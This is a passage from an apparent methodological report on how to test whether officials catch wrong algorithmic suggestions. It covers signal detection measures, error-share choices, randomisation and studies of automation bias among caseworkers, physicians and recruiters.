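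The system was right in ten of Nora's 50 disagreements with it. If she had switched in exactly those ten, she would have decided 90 cases correctly. If her 16 switches had included all ten, she would have decided 84 correctly. So Nora lost six cases by switching too often and eight more by switching in the wrong cases.

Guo and colleagues applied their method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues that used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Bansal's team suspected that explanations had failed to improve results because they made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants followed the AI more than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept, so persuading participants to trust it less would not have helped much.

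The figure of 90 for Nora assumes a perfect reviewer who always knows which side is right. A real official may have nothing in the file to show this, so the calculation probably overstates how much Nora could improve. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates are upper limits, and they checked their conclusions with a more cautious estimate.

### Sensitivity and bias

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose studying oversight with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise. Here the theory assumes that each algorithmic suggestion gives the official a weaker or stronger feeling that something is wrong. Wrong suggestions give a stronger feeling on average, but some correct suggestions give a stronger feeling than some wrong ones. The official rejects a suggestion when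 the feeling passes a threshold.

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures how far apart the average feelings for correct and wrong suggestions are. Bias, written c, measures where the official sets the threshold. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, use both measures for people who check an AI's work. The formulas need the catch rate (1 − b) and the false rejection rate (1 − a):

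d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.75) is 0.67 and z(0.25) is −0.67. Tom catches 75 per cent of errors and rejects 25 per cent of correct suggestions, so his d′ is about 1.35 and his c is 0.

Eva never rejects a correct suggestion, and z(0) is minus infinity. The usual fix, called the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to each count of rejections and 1 to each number of cases. Suppose Eva and Tom each saw 20 correct and 20 wrong suggestions. Eva's corrected catch rate is 10.5/21, or 0.5, and her corrected false rejection rate is 0.5/21, or 0.024. This gives:

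- d′ = 0 − (−1.98) = 1.98
- c = −½ × (0 − 1.98) = 0.99

With the same correction, Tom's d′ is 1.27 and his c is still 0. Eva's positive c means she needs strong signs of an error before she rejects a suggestion, which is a form of deference.

Eva has the higher sensitivity even though a − b is 0.5 for both. If the theory describes her correctly, she notices more than she acts on. With a neutral threshold, she would catch about 84 per cent of errors and wrongly reject 16 per cent of correct suggestions, which is better than Tom on both counts. But perhaps Eva recognises half of the errors with certainty and notices nothing odd about the others. Then making her more suspicious would only make her reject more suggestions at random. Her two rates fit both accounts, so experimenters could also ask how confident she is in each decision and check whether she is less sure when she accepts an error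 than when she accepts a correct suggestion.

The correction also makes extreme results depend on how many suggestions the test includes. If Eva had the same rates with 100 suggestions of each kind, her d′ would be 2.58 instead of 1.98. It is therefore best to report a and b alongside d′ and c.

A high d′ does not prove that people examined the suggestions. If the Dutch participants without advice were equally accurate on every kind of case, scoring their decisions as responses to the suggestions, which they never saw, would give a d′ of about 1.5.

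Experimenters have to record what officials do to find out whether they check the advice. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish between doubting an answer, trying to verify it and relying on it. They note that people can reject an answer without finding a specific error. In a permit experiment, the software could log whether the official opened the diploma before overruling the system.

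### What to randomise

Experimenters should randomly assign participants to conditions and randomise which cases come with wrong suggestions. If the wrong suggestions are all on hard cases, people will seem bad at catching errors when they are just struggling with the cases.

Experimenters can prepare three versions of every case: one with no suggestion, one with a correct suggestion and one with a wrong suggestion. For the graduate's permit, one set of rules would contain the graduate exception and another would lack it. Each participant sees only one version of each case, chosen at random. Across all participants, every case appears in all three versions, so differences in difficulty cancel out. People who have just spotted several wrong suggestions may take more care over the cases without advice, so experimenters can put those cases first or give them to a separate group.

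The order of cases should also be random, and wrong suggestions should include both grants and refusals. An official who grants nearly everything would catch almost every wrongful refusal but miss almost every wrongful grant, so a test with only wrongful refusals would overstate how well the official catches errors.

With more than two options, someone can reject a wrong suggestion and still choose a wrong answer. Participants in the experiment by von Felten and colleagues chose between a cold, influenza and dengue fever. If the patient has influenza and the AI suggests dengue, a participant who answers "cold" has rejected the error but not corrected it. Experimenters should report rejections and corrections separately, and the accuracy formula should use the correction rate in place of 1 − b.

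### Handling repeated answers from one person

If 60 people each see 15 wrong suggestions, the experiment produces 900 answers, but they are not independent, because someone who follows one wrong suggestion is more likely to follow the next. If any two answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the standard correction divides 900 by 1 + 14 × 0.2, or 3.8. The answers then contain about as much information as single answers from 237 different people. An analysis that treats all 900 as independent will make chance differences look significant.

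A common solution is mixed-effects logistic regression, which *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* used. It estimates how the odds of following a suggestion depend on the condition and on whether the suggestion is correct, while allowing for some people being more deferential than others. The model should also allow for differences between cases, because otherwise one unusually confusing file could look like a general weakness.

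To test whether a new screen improves discrimination, researchers need to include in the model an interaction between the screen and the correctness of the suggestion. A main effect of the screen would show only that people followed more or fewer suggestions overall. Because the model works with odds, the researchers should also convert its results into percentages for a and b.

An alternative is bootstrapping, in which the analyst repeatedly draws a random sample from the data and recalculates the result to see how much it varies. In an example with 200 people making 20 decisions each, Guo and colleagues describe drawing from the 4,000 individual decisions. This treats decisions by the same person as independent, which will usually make the result look too certain. Drawing whole participants, with all their answers, avoids the problem.

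Judging one official takes far more cases than comparing groups. An official who catches nine of 15 errors has a catch rate of 60 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 36 to 80 per cent. Peh and colleagues add that in tests of practical work, a person's score depends heavily on which tasks they get. An official who spots wrong salaries may miss forged diplomas, so an agency assessing individuals needs to plant many errors of several kinds.

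## Choosing how many suggestions are wrong

Half the suggestions in the Dutch experiment were wrong. No office would keep a system with that error rate, but a high error share lets experimenters observe many errors in a short session. It also changes the task, because the error share determines how useful a suggestion is and how risky it is to overrule, and can affect how carefully people check.

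### Half-wrong advice with two options

Suppose 30 people apply for a permit and 20 of them qualify. A system gets half of each group wrong, so it suggests granting a permit to 10 of the 20 who qualify and to 5 of the 10 who don't. Two-thirds of its 15 suggestions to grant are correct, but two-thirds of all the applicants qualify, so the official learns nothing from a suggestion to grant. The official also learns nothing from a suggestion to refuse, since 10 of those 15 applicants qualify too.

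A system that is wrong half the time is no better than a coin toss, and following it can only lower the accuracy of someone who knows the rules. The Dutch participants decided 77 per cent of cases correctly without advice. If they had blindly followed the system in one case out of ten and decided the rest as well as before, they would have scored about 75 per cent.

The advice is useful if the errors are unevenly spread. If all 15 mistakes were about applicants who qualify, the system would suggest only five grants, all of them correct, and an official who worked this out could safely accept every suggestion to grant. Errors can also follow a visible pattern. If the system is always wrong about recent graduates, an official can learn to do the opposite of what it suggests for them. Janssen and colleagues don't report how the errors were distributed, so the suggestions in their experiment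 may have contained some information.

### Why the Dutch scores may have risen anyway

If the suggestions were worthless, something else must have raised the average score from 23.20 to 24.65 with machine learning and to 25.80 with business rules.

The gain with business rules may have come from showing participants the rules, which could have reminded them of the law even when the suggestion was wrong. But the machine learning screen showed no rules, so the gain there must have another explanation.

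The certainty score might help participants identify wrong suggestions without reading the files. Suppose the model was highly certain about 12 of its 15 correct suggestions and only 3 of its 15 wrong ones. A participant who accepted the high-certainty suggestions and reversed the rest would get 24 of the 30 cases right. However, a model can be very certain about errors that come from skewed training data or wrong input, as the planted errors did.

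People may also have paid closer attention, since a suggestion that contradicts your own view is a reason to look again, even if it comes from a coin toss. Participants made 6.8 mistakes without advice, and a coin toss would contradict about 3.4 of them. To reach the machine-learning score, people would have had to correct 43 per cent of those without changing any correct decisions to wrong ones, which seems possible. To reach the business-rules score, they would have had to correct 76 per cent, which is a lot to expect from a second look alone.

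Practice could also explain the difference in scores if the same people worked in all three conditions. The researchers list the conditions in the order no support, machine learning, business rules, which is also the order of the scores. They say they randomised the sequence of decisions, but it isn't clear whether this included the order of the conditions. If different people worked in each condition, the groups may have been unequal to begin with, because the researchers call the study a quasi-experiment and don't describe assigning people to conditions at random.

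Much of the gain with business rules probably came from the rules themselves, and the gain with machine learning could have come from a second look, but the published data aren't enough to confirm either. It is less likely that wrong suggestions themselves help. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which the AI's advice was usually wrong. When nothing was at stake, people with access to the AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right. When the researchers rewarded accuracy, participants consulted the AI less and answered more accurately.

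### Caseworkers with good and bad chatbots

Advice that is wrong half the time is much more useful when a question has more options. With four options, a guess is right 25 per cent of the time, so this advice is right twice as often as a guess. With four options, advice becomes worthless only when 75 per cent of it is wrong, and with five, only when 80 per cent is wrong.

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested advice at ten levels of accuracy. The participants were 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, with about four years of experience on average. They help people apply for SNAP, the US food-benefit programme formerly called food stamps, but do not decide on the applications. Each caseworker answered 45 questions about the programme's rules in California, with four or five options per question. One question was whether a client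 could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, which depends on the client's age and disability status. The questions were deliberately difficult. Their topics came from mistakes that government agencies had made in real cases, and two experts confirmed each answer.

A control group of 31 caseworkers saw no suggestions. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers randomly assigned how many of each caseworker's 45 suggestions were wrong, from none to 21, so the chatbot's accuracy ranged from 100 to 53 per cent. The suggestions came from language models, and for each question the researchers chose the most helpful correct suggestion and the most plausible wrong one.

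The average accuracy of the advice in this table is calculated from the number of caseworkers at each level.

| Advice | Caseworkers | Average accuracy of advice | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | – | 49% |
| Low quality (53–73% correct) | 26 | 63% | 57% |
| Medium quality (80–93% correct) | 17 | 87% | 73% |
| High quality (96–100% correct) | 51 | 98% | 76% |

Even low-quality advice raised scores by 8 percentage points. This is less puzzling than the Dutch result, because caseworkers who followed every suggestion from a low-quality chatbot would have scored 63 per cent on average, more than they scored on their own. Only eight caseworkers received the 53 per cent version, too few to measure precisely the effect of advice that is wrong about half the time.

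The researchers had plausible wrong suggestions for 35 questions. The next table compares caseworkers' accuracy on these questions when they saw no suggestion, a correct one or a wrong one. The last column, calculated from the other three, gives the share of wrong suggestions above which advice would do more harm than good, assuming that people respond to suggestions in the same way however many are wrong.

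| Questions | No advice | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Advice does harm above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% | 19% wrong |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% | 44% wrong |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% | 83% wrong |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 18.5% | 64% wrong |

On easy questions, a correct suggestion raised accuracy by 10 points and a wrong one lowered it by 45. Many caseworkers evidently gave up an answer they would have got right on their own. On hard questions, they had few correct answers to give up. An agency whose officials already decide most cases correctly resembles the first row, where advice has to be right more than four times out of five to avoid lowering accuracy overall.

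That row is based on only four questions. The researchers also classified questions as easy because the control group had done well on them, which probably makes the 75 per cent a little too high. But luck can hardly explain a fall of 45 points.

### Why better advice stopped helping much

Gosciak and colleagues found that caseworkers' accuracy fell further behind the chatbot's as the chatbot improved. They call this the "AI underreliance plateau". With a perfect chatbot, caseworkers got only 65 per cent of hard questions right.

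The limit follows from the accuracy formula. When hardly any suggestions are wrong, a person's score is the share of correct suggestions they follow. The caseworkers reported following about 70 per cent of suggestions, and their agreement with the chatbot did not differ significantly between good and bad versions. They could not tell how good their chatbot was, and the correlation between its perceived and real accuracy was practically zero (0.04).

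It is less clear that caseworkers' scores level off once chatbot accuracy passes 90 per cent. On the 35 questions, replacing a wrong suggestion with a correct one raised caseworkers' accuracy from 18.5 to 73 per cent, so each extra percentage point of chatbot accuracy should add about 0.54 points to their score. Chatbot accuracy was 35 points higher in the high-quality group than in the low-quality group, and caseworkers scored 19 points higher, a gain of 0.55 points per point of chatbot accuracy. This overall pattern is what we would expect if caseworkers rejected the same share of correct suggestions at every level of chatbot accuracy. The high-quality group scored only 3 points above the medium-quality group, where this calculation predicts 6, but the medium group had only 17 people, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

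The researchers attribute the plateau to a lack of trust and consider unused correct advice a much bigger problem than wrong advice. Which problem is bigger depends on how hard the questions are. Caseworkers found these questions hard, so they had much more to gain from trusting a good chatbot than people who are right 95 per cent of the time on their own.

### Physicians with errors in half their cases

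A physician who writes down a diagnosis has far more than five options, so advice that is wrong half the time could in principle still be very informative. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. About 70 per cent of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

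Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the diagnoses and the reasoning. Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent, while those given flawed ones averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians given flawed recommendations named the correct diagnosis as their first choice in 76.1 per cent of cases, compared with 90.5 per cent for the other group.

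These averages cover all six cases, including the three where both groups received sound advice. The trial's registration, Akhtar and colleagues' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), specifies that both groups see the same cases. If the entire loss came from the three cases with planted errors, physicians lost about 28 points on those cases. The loss on those cases would be smaller if physicians who noticed an error became suspicious and also did worse on the cases with sound advice.

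The trial had no group without advice. It therefore shows how much worse physicians do when half the advice is wrong than when all of it is correct, but not whether they would have done better without advice.

### What changes when errors are rare

If half of all suggestions are wrong, an official who overrules one at random is as likely to correct an error as to create one. If a quarter are wrong, the official is three times as likely to create an error as to correct one, and if one in a hundred is wrong, 99 times as likely. To correct more errors than they create at that last rate, officials must be more than 99 times as likely to reject a wrong suggestion as a correct one.

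People don't come close to this in experiments. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75 per cent of the time, and participants who overruled it were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. That is only somewhat better than overruling at random. The different versions of the advice changed how often participants followed it, but not how well they distinguished correct advice from wrong.

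People may also check less when errors are rare. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, explains why with a simple model in which checking takes effort but always leads to the right answer. Suppose an official thinks checking is worthwhile only if a suggestion has less than a 90 per cent chance of being right. The official checks everything and makes no mistakes when the system is right 85 per cent of the time, but checks nothing and makes mistakes in 5 per cent of cases when it is right 95 per cent of the time, so better advice leads to worse decisions. Advice known to be useless does no harm in this model, because officials ignore it and do the work themselves.

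Dell'Acqua tested the idea in an experiment that predates the current chatbots. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge from 44 CVs whether applicants had enough mathematical ability for a software job. Some worked without AI, and others had an AI that was right about 75, 85 or 100 per cent of the time. The recruiters knew their AI's accuracy and had eight practice rounds with it in which they learned whether each decision was correct.

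Recruiters with the 85 per cent AI followed it more often and spent less time on each CV than those with the 75 per cent AI. They were also less accurate on average, but this finding is weaker than the paper's title implies, because the difference was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that included how confident recruiters were, and not when Dell'Acqua counted right and wrong decisions. Both groups did better than recruiters without AI, and those with the perfect AI did best. The experiment is good evidence that people put in less effort when they know the advice they get is better, but it only weakly supports the idea that an agency should choose a worse system.

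People can miss things because they are rare, even when trying to find them. Researchers call this the prevalence effect and have documented it in radiology and airport baggage screening. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When 10 per cent of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1 per cent of them on average. As cancerous cells became more common, the students missed a smaller share but raised more false alarms.

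The students were looking for cells rather than wrong suggestions, so the figure doesn't apply to officials. But an official who checks a good system has a similar task, because nearly every suggestion is fine and the official gets used to answering "fine". In a second experiment, Epping and colleagues used a medical labelling app that mixed real images with practice images, on which people received feedback. Cancerous cells appeared in 20 per cent of the real images. When half of the practice images showed cancerous cells, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the real images and raised more false alarms than when 20 per cent did. The real images were the same in both cases, so the practice images had changed how suspicious people were. A test in which half the suggestions are wrong could make officials more suspicious in the same way, at least if they notice the errors.

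Adding reviewers does not necessarily solve the problem. When the researchers combined seven students' answers by majority vote, the group missed even more of the rare cells than the average student did, because most students made the same mistake. Janssen and colleagues propose having several people check each decision. This would work better if a single objection could reopen a case, though that rule would also produce more false alarms.

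### Obvious and subtle errors

Two tests with the same share of wrong suggestions can differ greatly in difficulty, because a typing mistake is easier to spot than a missing legal exception. Gosciak and colleagues chose the most plausible wrong suggestions, so caseworkers would probably have caught more of a chatbot's ordinary mistakes.

A wrong suggestion can also be convincing when the case is easy. On the four easy questions, three-quarters of caseworkers answered correctly without help, but only 30 per cent did after a wrong suggestion. Experimenters should therefore measure the difficulty of the case and the plausibility of the error separately. They could measure difficulty by giving the case to a group that gets no advice, and plausibility by asking a few experts to rate each wrong suggestion before the test.

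People may be more likely to catch a subtle error right after an obvious one. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants oversaw an AI agent whose work sometimes contained a defect that produced no visible sign of failure. They resolved the defect in 12 of 24 cases when the task came immediately after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive. But if alertness does fade that fast, a test in which half the suggestions are wrong will overestimate how many subtle errors people catch at work. In a random sequence, half the errors in such a test come right after another error, which almost never happens in an office where one suggestion in a hundred is wrong.

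A run of correct suggestions may have the opposite effect. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly fell from about 80 per cent to between 20 and 46 per cent, depending on their experience. Every radiologist saw the opening run of correct suggestions, so the experiment does not show how much of the fall was due to it. An experimenter could find out by giving half the participants an early error.

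People also rate an AI lower after obvious errors. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants gave a system an average rating of 56 when it missed people who were easy to see, 73 when the people were moderately hard to see, and about 95 when it performed perfectly. But a lower opinion does not always change what people do. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people saw an AI tool fail at either easy or hard diagrams and then bid for the chance to use it. They bid almost the same amount after errors on easy diagrams (23 cents) as after errors on hard ones (25 cents).

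### Whether to tell participants the error share

Unlike the Dutch participants, Dell'Acqua's recruiters knew how often the suggestions would be right. This may be one reason they adjusted to the quality of their AI and the Los Angeles caseworkers did not, although the recruiters also received feedback during practice.

People may react too weakly to the error rate even when they know it. Anthis and colleagues showed participants ten attempts by the AI tool, of which one, three or five failed, and then summarised the results. Participants bid for the chance to use the tool and win 50 cents if they succeeded. If they had expected the tool to keep failing at the same rate, that chance would have been worth 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five. They bid an average of 27 cents and 21 cents. Success also depended on the participants' own instructions to the tool, which may partly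 explain the low bids after one failure.

An AI's general accuracy is different from its share of errors in a particular test. In a follow-up to the physician trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on three other AI models' ratings of the recommendation's accuracy. This group scored 7.6 points higher. The same group received both aids, so the benefit may have come entirely from the traffic light, because a benchmark figure doesn't identify which recommendations are wrong.

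If participants know that half the suggestions are wrong, they have good reason to judge each case themselves, and the test mainly measures their own knowledge. If they know nothing about the error rate, they rely on whatever trust they already have in such systems. An agency that wants to predict behaviour at work should tell participants what its officials would normally know about the system. But if it quotes the real system's 98 per cent accuracy and then plants errors in half the cases, it misleads participants, and attentive ones will soon notice.

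### From a half-wrong test to an office with few errors

A test in which half the suggestions are wrong can show whether people recognise a particular error under favourable conditions. If trained officials miss an uncoded exception in such a test, they will probably miss it in an office where errors are rare. A good result is harder to interpret, because the same officials may be less suspicious and less attentive at work.

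Tom, the invented official from the previous section, catches 75 per cent of errors and rejects 25 per cent of correct suggestions. Suppose he moves to an office where 10 of 1,000 suggestions are wrong. If he works as before, he will catch seven or eight errors and reject about 248 correct suggestions, which his manager is unlikely to tolerate. If he becomes less suspicious and rejects only 5 per cent of correct suggestions, signal detection theory predicts that he will catch 38 per cent of errors, assuming he is still as good at telling wrong suggestions from correct ones. He will then catch about four errors and reject about 50 correct suggestions.

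A total score from a test in which half the suggestions are wrong is a very poor guide to an office where few are, because accuracy there depends almost entirely on how often people reject correct suggestions. If the Dutch participants had followed correct and wrong suggestions at the same rates as in the experiment, but only one suggestion in a hundred had been wrong, the published averages would be consistent with an accuracy anywhere from 72 to almost 100 per cent with business rules, and from 65 to almost 100 per cent with machine learning. Participants scored 77 per cent without advice, so the published averages alone do not establish that either kind of advice would help.

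Varying the error share, as Gosciak and colleagues did, is better but requires enough wrong suggestions at each level. Their 51 caseworkers with high-quality chatbots saw only 49 wrong suggestions in total, while the 26 with low-quality chatbots saw 432. The finding that people reject too much good advice therefore applies when errors are rare, but the finding about how badly wrong suggestions mislead them comes mostly from caseworkers who saw frequent errors.

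An agency could run two versions of its test, one with half the suggestions wrong and one with an error rate closer to its own system's. The second version requires officials to decide many more cases. If 5 per cent of suggestions are wrong, 100 officials must decide 60 cases each to produce 300 decisions on wrong suggestions, compared with six cases each if half are wrong.

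## Choosing what the adviser shows: rules, certainty scores, explanations or evidence

After setting the share of wrong suggestions, experimenters have to decide what else to show the official. The screen might show only the word "refuse", or also the rules behind it, a certainty score, a written explanation or quotes from the file. Janssen and colleagues found that participants made slightly more correct decisions with business rules than with machine learning, and concluded that people decide better when they can see how an algorithm reached its suggestion.

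Later experiments that changed only the display give that conclusion little support. Showing reasons for a suggestion usually makes people follow it more often, whether it is right or wrong. People have caught more errors when the screen pointed out something unusual in the case or gave arguments for other answers.

### How visible reasons could help or mislead

When the adviser shows its rule, the official can compare it with the case. In the graduate's permit example, an official who knows the exception can see the mistake in the line "salary threshold: €3,000". This only works if the mistake shows in the reasons on the screen, and if the official knows the law or checks the file.

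But an explanation can also make wrong advice more convincing. "€2,600 is below the threshold of €3,000" is correct arithmetic and looks like a complete answer, so an official who half remembers an exception may stop looking for it. Extra detail can also hide a mistake, because someone who reads a dozen correct steps has less attention left to notice that none of them mentions the diploma.

*Unveiling the hidden layer*, by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, reports an experiment that found both effects. Two hundred people classified prices with the help of an AI, and some also saw which features had influenced each answer it gave. Participants who found the AI more transparent were less likely to give up a right answer for wrong advice, other things being equal. But they also thought the AI more competent and held it more responsible for the result, and people with those attitudes gave up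 right answers more often. The researchers randomised the explanations but not the attitudes, so the experiment doesn't prove that the attitudes caused the mistakes.

### Separating the rules from everything else

The Dutch experiment can't isolate the effect of showing rules, because the two screens also differed in whether they showed a certainty score, and perhaps in how easy the errors were to spot. A cleaner experiment would show every group that gets advice the same list of suggestions, some of them wrong.

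A cleaner experiment would use one list of suggestions, some of them wrong, and show it to every group that gets advice.

| Group | What the group is for |
|---|---|
| No advice | Baseline |
| Rules, but no suggestion | Tests whether the rules help just by reminding people of the law |
| Suggestion only | Measures the effect of a bare suggestion |
| Suggestion and rules | Measures what the rules add to a bare suggestion |
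| Suggestion and certainty score | Measures what the score adds to a bare suggestion |
| Suggestion, rules and score | Tests whether rules and score alter each other's effect |

The experimenters could tell half of each advised group that the suggestions came from written rules and the other half that they came from machine learning, but this would test only the effect of the label. The two kinds of system also make different errors, so the planted errors should include both exceptions the rules leave out and mistakes caused by skewed data. The experimenters should measure separately how often officials follow each type.

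Certainty scores should come from a real model. If experimenters invent them and give every wrong suggestion a low score, participants can catch the errors by looking at the scores.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated apartment prices with help from a statistical model. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same apartments and predictions. Some people saw the model's formula and others saw only its output, and the model used either two facts about each apartment or eight.

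In the first experiment, ten of the 12 test apartments were ordinary. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's prices for them were much too high. People who could see the formula corrected these prices less than people who could not. They were also no better at following the model on the ordinary apartments, though those who saw the two-fact formula could predict the model's output more accurately.

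The researchers suspected that the formula distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, they told some participants that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula nearly disappeared. This suggests that an agency might do more good by showing a note such as "applicant graduated last year" than by showing a full list of steps. The evidence on errors comes from only two apartments, which participants always saw last, and from people with no professional knowledge of the market.

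### When people have nothing to compare a rule with

In *Evaluating XAI*, Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) tested rules more directly. Healthy participants imagined that they had diabetes and chose insulin doses with a system's advice. Some saw a rule, for example that the system advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees and would have advised a normal dose if it had been above 30. Others saw similar past days on which the advice had proved correct, and a control group saw no explanation.

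Rules and examples both seemed to make people follow the advice more, even when it was wrong, although the researchers had expected the rules to be too dry to persuade anyone. Neither rules nor examples led to better decisions, and the rules only slightly improved people's understanding of how the system behaved.

These participants could not know whether 10 degrees was the right threshold. An immigration official can look up the salary threshold, so the experiment does not rule out a benefit from business rules. It does show that a rule can persuade people even when its tone is factual.

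Explanations did help in *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, an experiment in which 501 people decided which mushrooms to pick with an AI's help. Showing the most similar examples improved decisions more than other kinds of explanation did. Explanations worked particularly well when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong classification. This fits the idea that people need something they can compare for themselves, such as how alike two mushrooms look.

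### Written explanations

A language model can write fluent reasons for any suggestion. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested how such reasons affected 257 medical students in China. For each of 15 patients, students divided 100 percentage points among five possible medicines, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o and then divided the points again. The advice was right in 73 per cent of cases. Half the students also saw the reasons for it.

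An earlier draft by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, *AI Transparency Paradox*, has the detailed results. The figures in the table are the average percentage that students finally assigned to the correct medicine.

| | Advice only | Advice with explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | 87.4 | 93.7 | +6.3 |
| Correct advice, student's first answer wrong | 74.6 | 88.4 | +13.8 |
| Wrong advice | 14.3 | 9.4 | −4.9 |
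| Wrong advice, student's first answer right | 35.7 | 21.3 | −14.4 |

(The draft's abstract gives the main effects as 4.3 and 4.6 points, which don't match its own table. The later version uses 6.3 and 4.9.)

The last row matters most for catching errors. Before seeing the wrong advice, these students had given the correct medicine an average of 79.9 per cent. That fell to 35.7 per cent after advice without an explanation and to 21.3 per cent after advice with one. The explanation added to the drop, but the wrong advice alone caused most of it.

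The same is true of another figure that Khanna and colleagues emphasise. When the advice was correct, students with explanations changed their answers as if the AI were right 88 per cent of the time, when it was actually right 73 per cent of the time. But students without explanations behaved as if it were right 84 per cent of the time.

At these rates, explanations raise average accuracy as long as fewer than 56 per cent of suggestions are wrong. An agency that looks only at average accuracy would therefore keep them, even though they make officials less likely to catch a wrong suggestion.

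Khanna and colleagues argue that people take a good explanation as a sign of a good answer. This often works with human advisers, who tend to hesitate or hedge when unsure, but a language model can write just as fluently when it is wrong. The students' confidence rose with the explanations even when the advice was wrong.

*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations reduced the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct explanations were not significantly better than no explanation.

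Knowledge of the subject may protect people from wrong advice. In an experiment on diagnosing skin conditions, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that explanations from a language model made lay people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Experienced primary care doctors benefited in both cases. Lead author Orson Xu comments in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the people who could gain most from AI are often those it is most likely to mislead.

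But an explanation can still mislead people who know the answer if they are unsure of it. Among the Chinese students, those who were competent but uncertain lost 12.4 points when wrong advice came with an explanation. Many officials will be similarly unsure of a legal exception that they know but rarely use.

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Khanna and colleagues read this as a mandate for explanations, but the wording they quote does not require agencies to show a paragraph of reasons beside each suggestion.

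### Evidence without a verdict

A system can also find relevant material and leave the conclusion to the person. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Online workers judged whether AI-written sentences were factually accurate. A second AI searched the web, picked out quotes, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a certainty score. To see what each part of this output contributed, the researchers showed different parts to different groups. They compared nine displays against a group that received no assistance, with about 72 people per group.

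The main results cover 280 difficult sentences on which the AI was at most 62 per cent certain. Its verdict was right for about 60 per cent of them.

When the AI's hidden verdict was right, people who saw only the search results and selected quotes were correct 79.3 per cent of the time, compared with 71.3 per cent for people without assistance. When it was wrong, the figures were 64.0 and 61.5 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Search results without selected quotes neither helped nor harmed.

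People who saw quotes, reasoning and verdicts together got 84 to 86 per cent right when the AI was right, the best result of any display. But they did significantly worse than unassisted people when it was wrong. So did people who saw a verdict with either reasoning or a certainty score, while a verdict alone did no statistically clear harm.

The quotes probably helped because they could be useful even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. In the permit example, such a system would show the official the salary clause and the diploma without suggesting whether to grant or refuse the permit. An agency that chose this display would give up algorithmic advice in the usual sense, but it would still depend on the system to find the diploma.

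The overall benefit of quotes is less certain than these figures suggest. Accuracy across all 280 sentences was significantly higher with quotes than without assistance (p = 0.023), but a Bonferroni correction for nine displays would require p below 0.006.

The quotes also no longer gave a significant benefit on the difficult sentences in a later round, after the workers had practised. By then, the workers' unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent, and the full display with reasoning, verdict and score reduced their overall accuracy. Officials who decide the same kind of case every day are more like the practised workers, so an agency should not test a display only on beginners.

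### Certainty scores

A certainty score should help people see which suggestions need a closer look. This works only if wrong suggestions tend to have lower scores and people pay attention to the difference.

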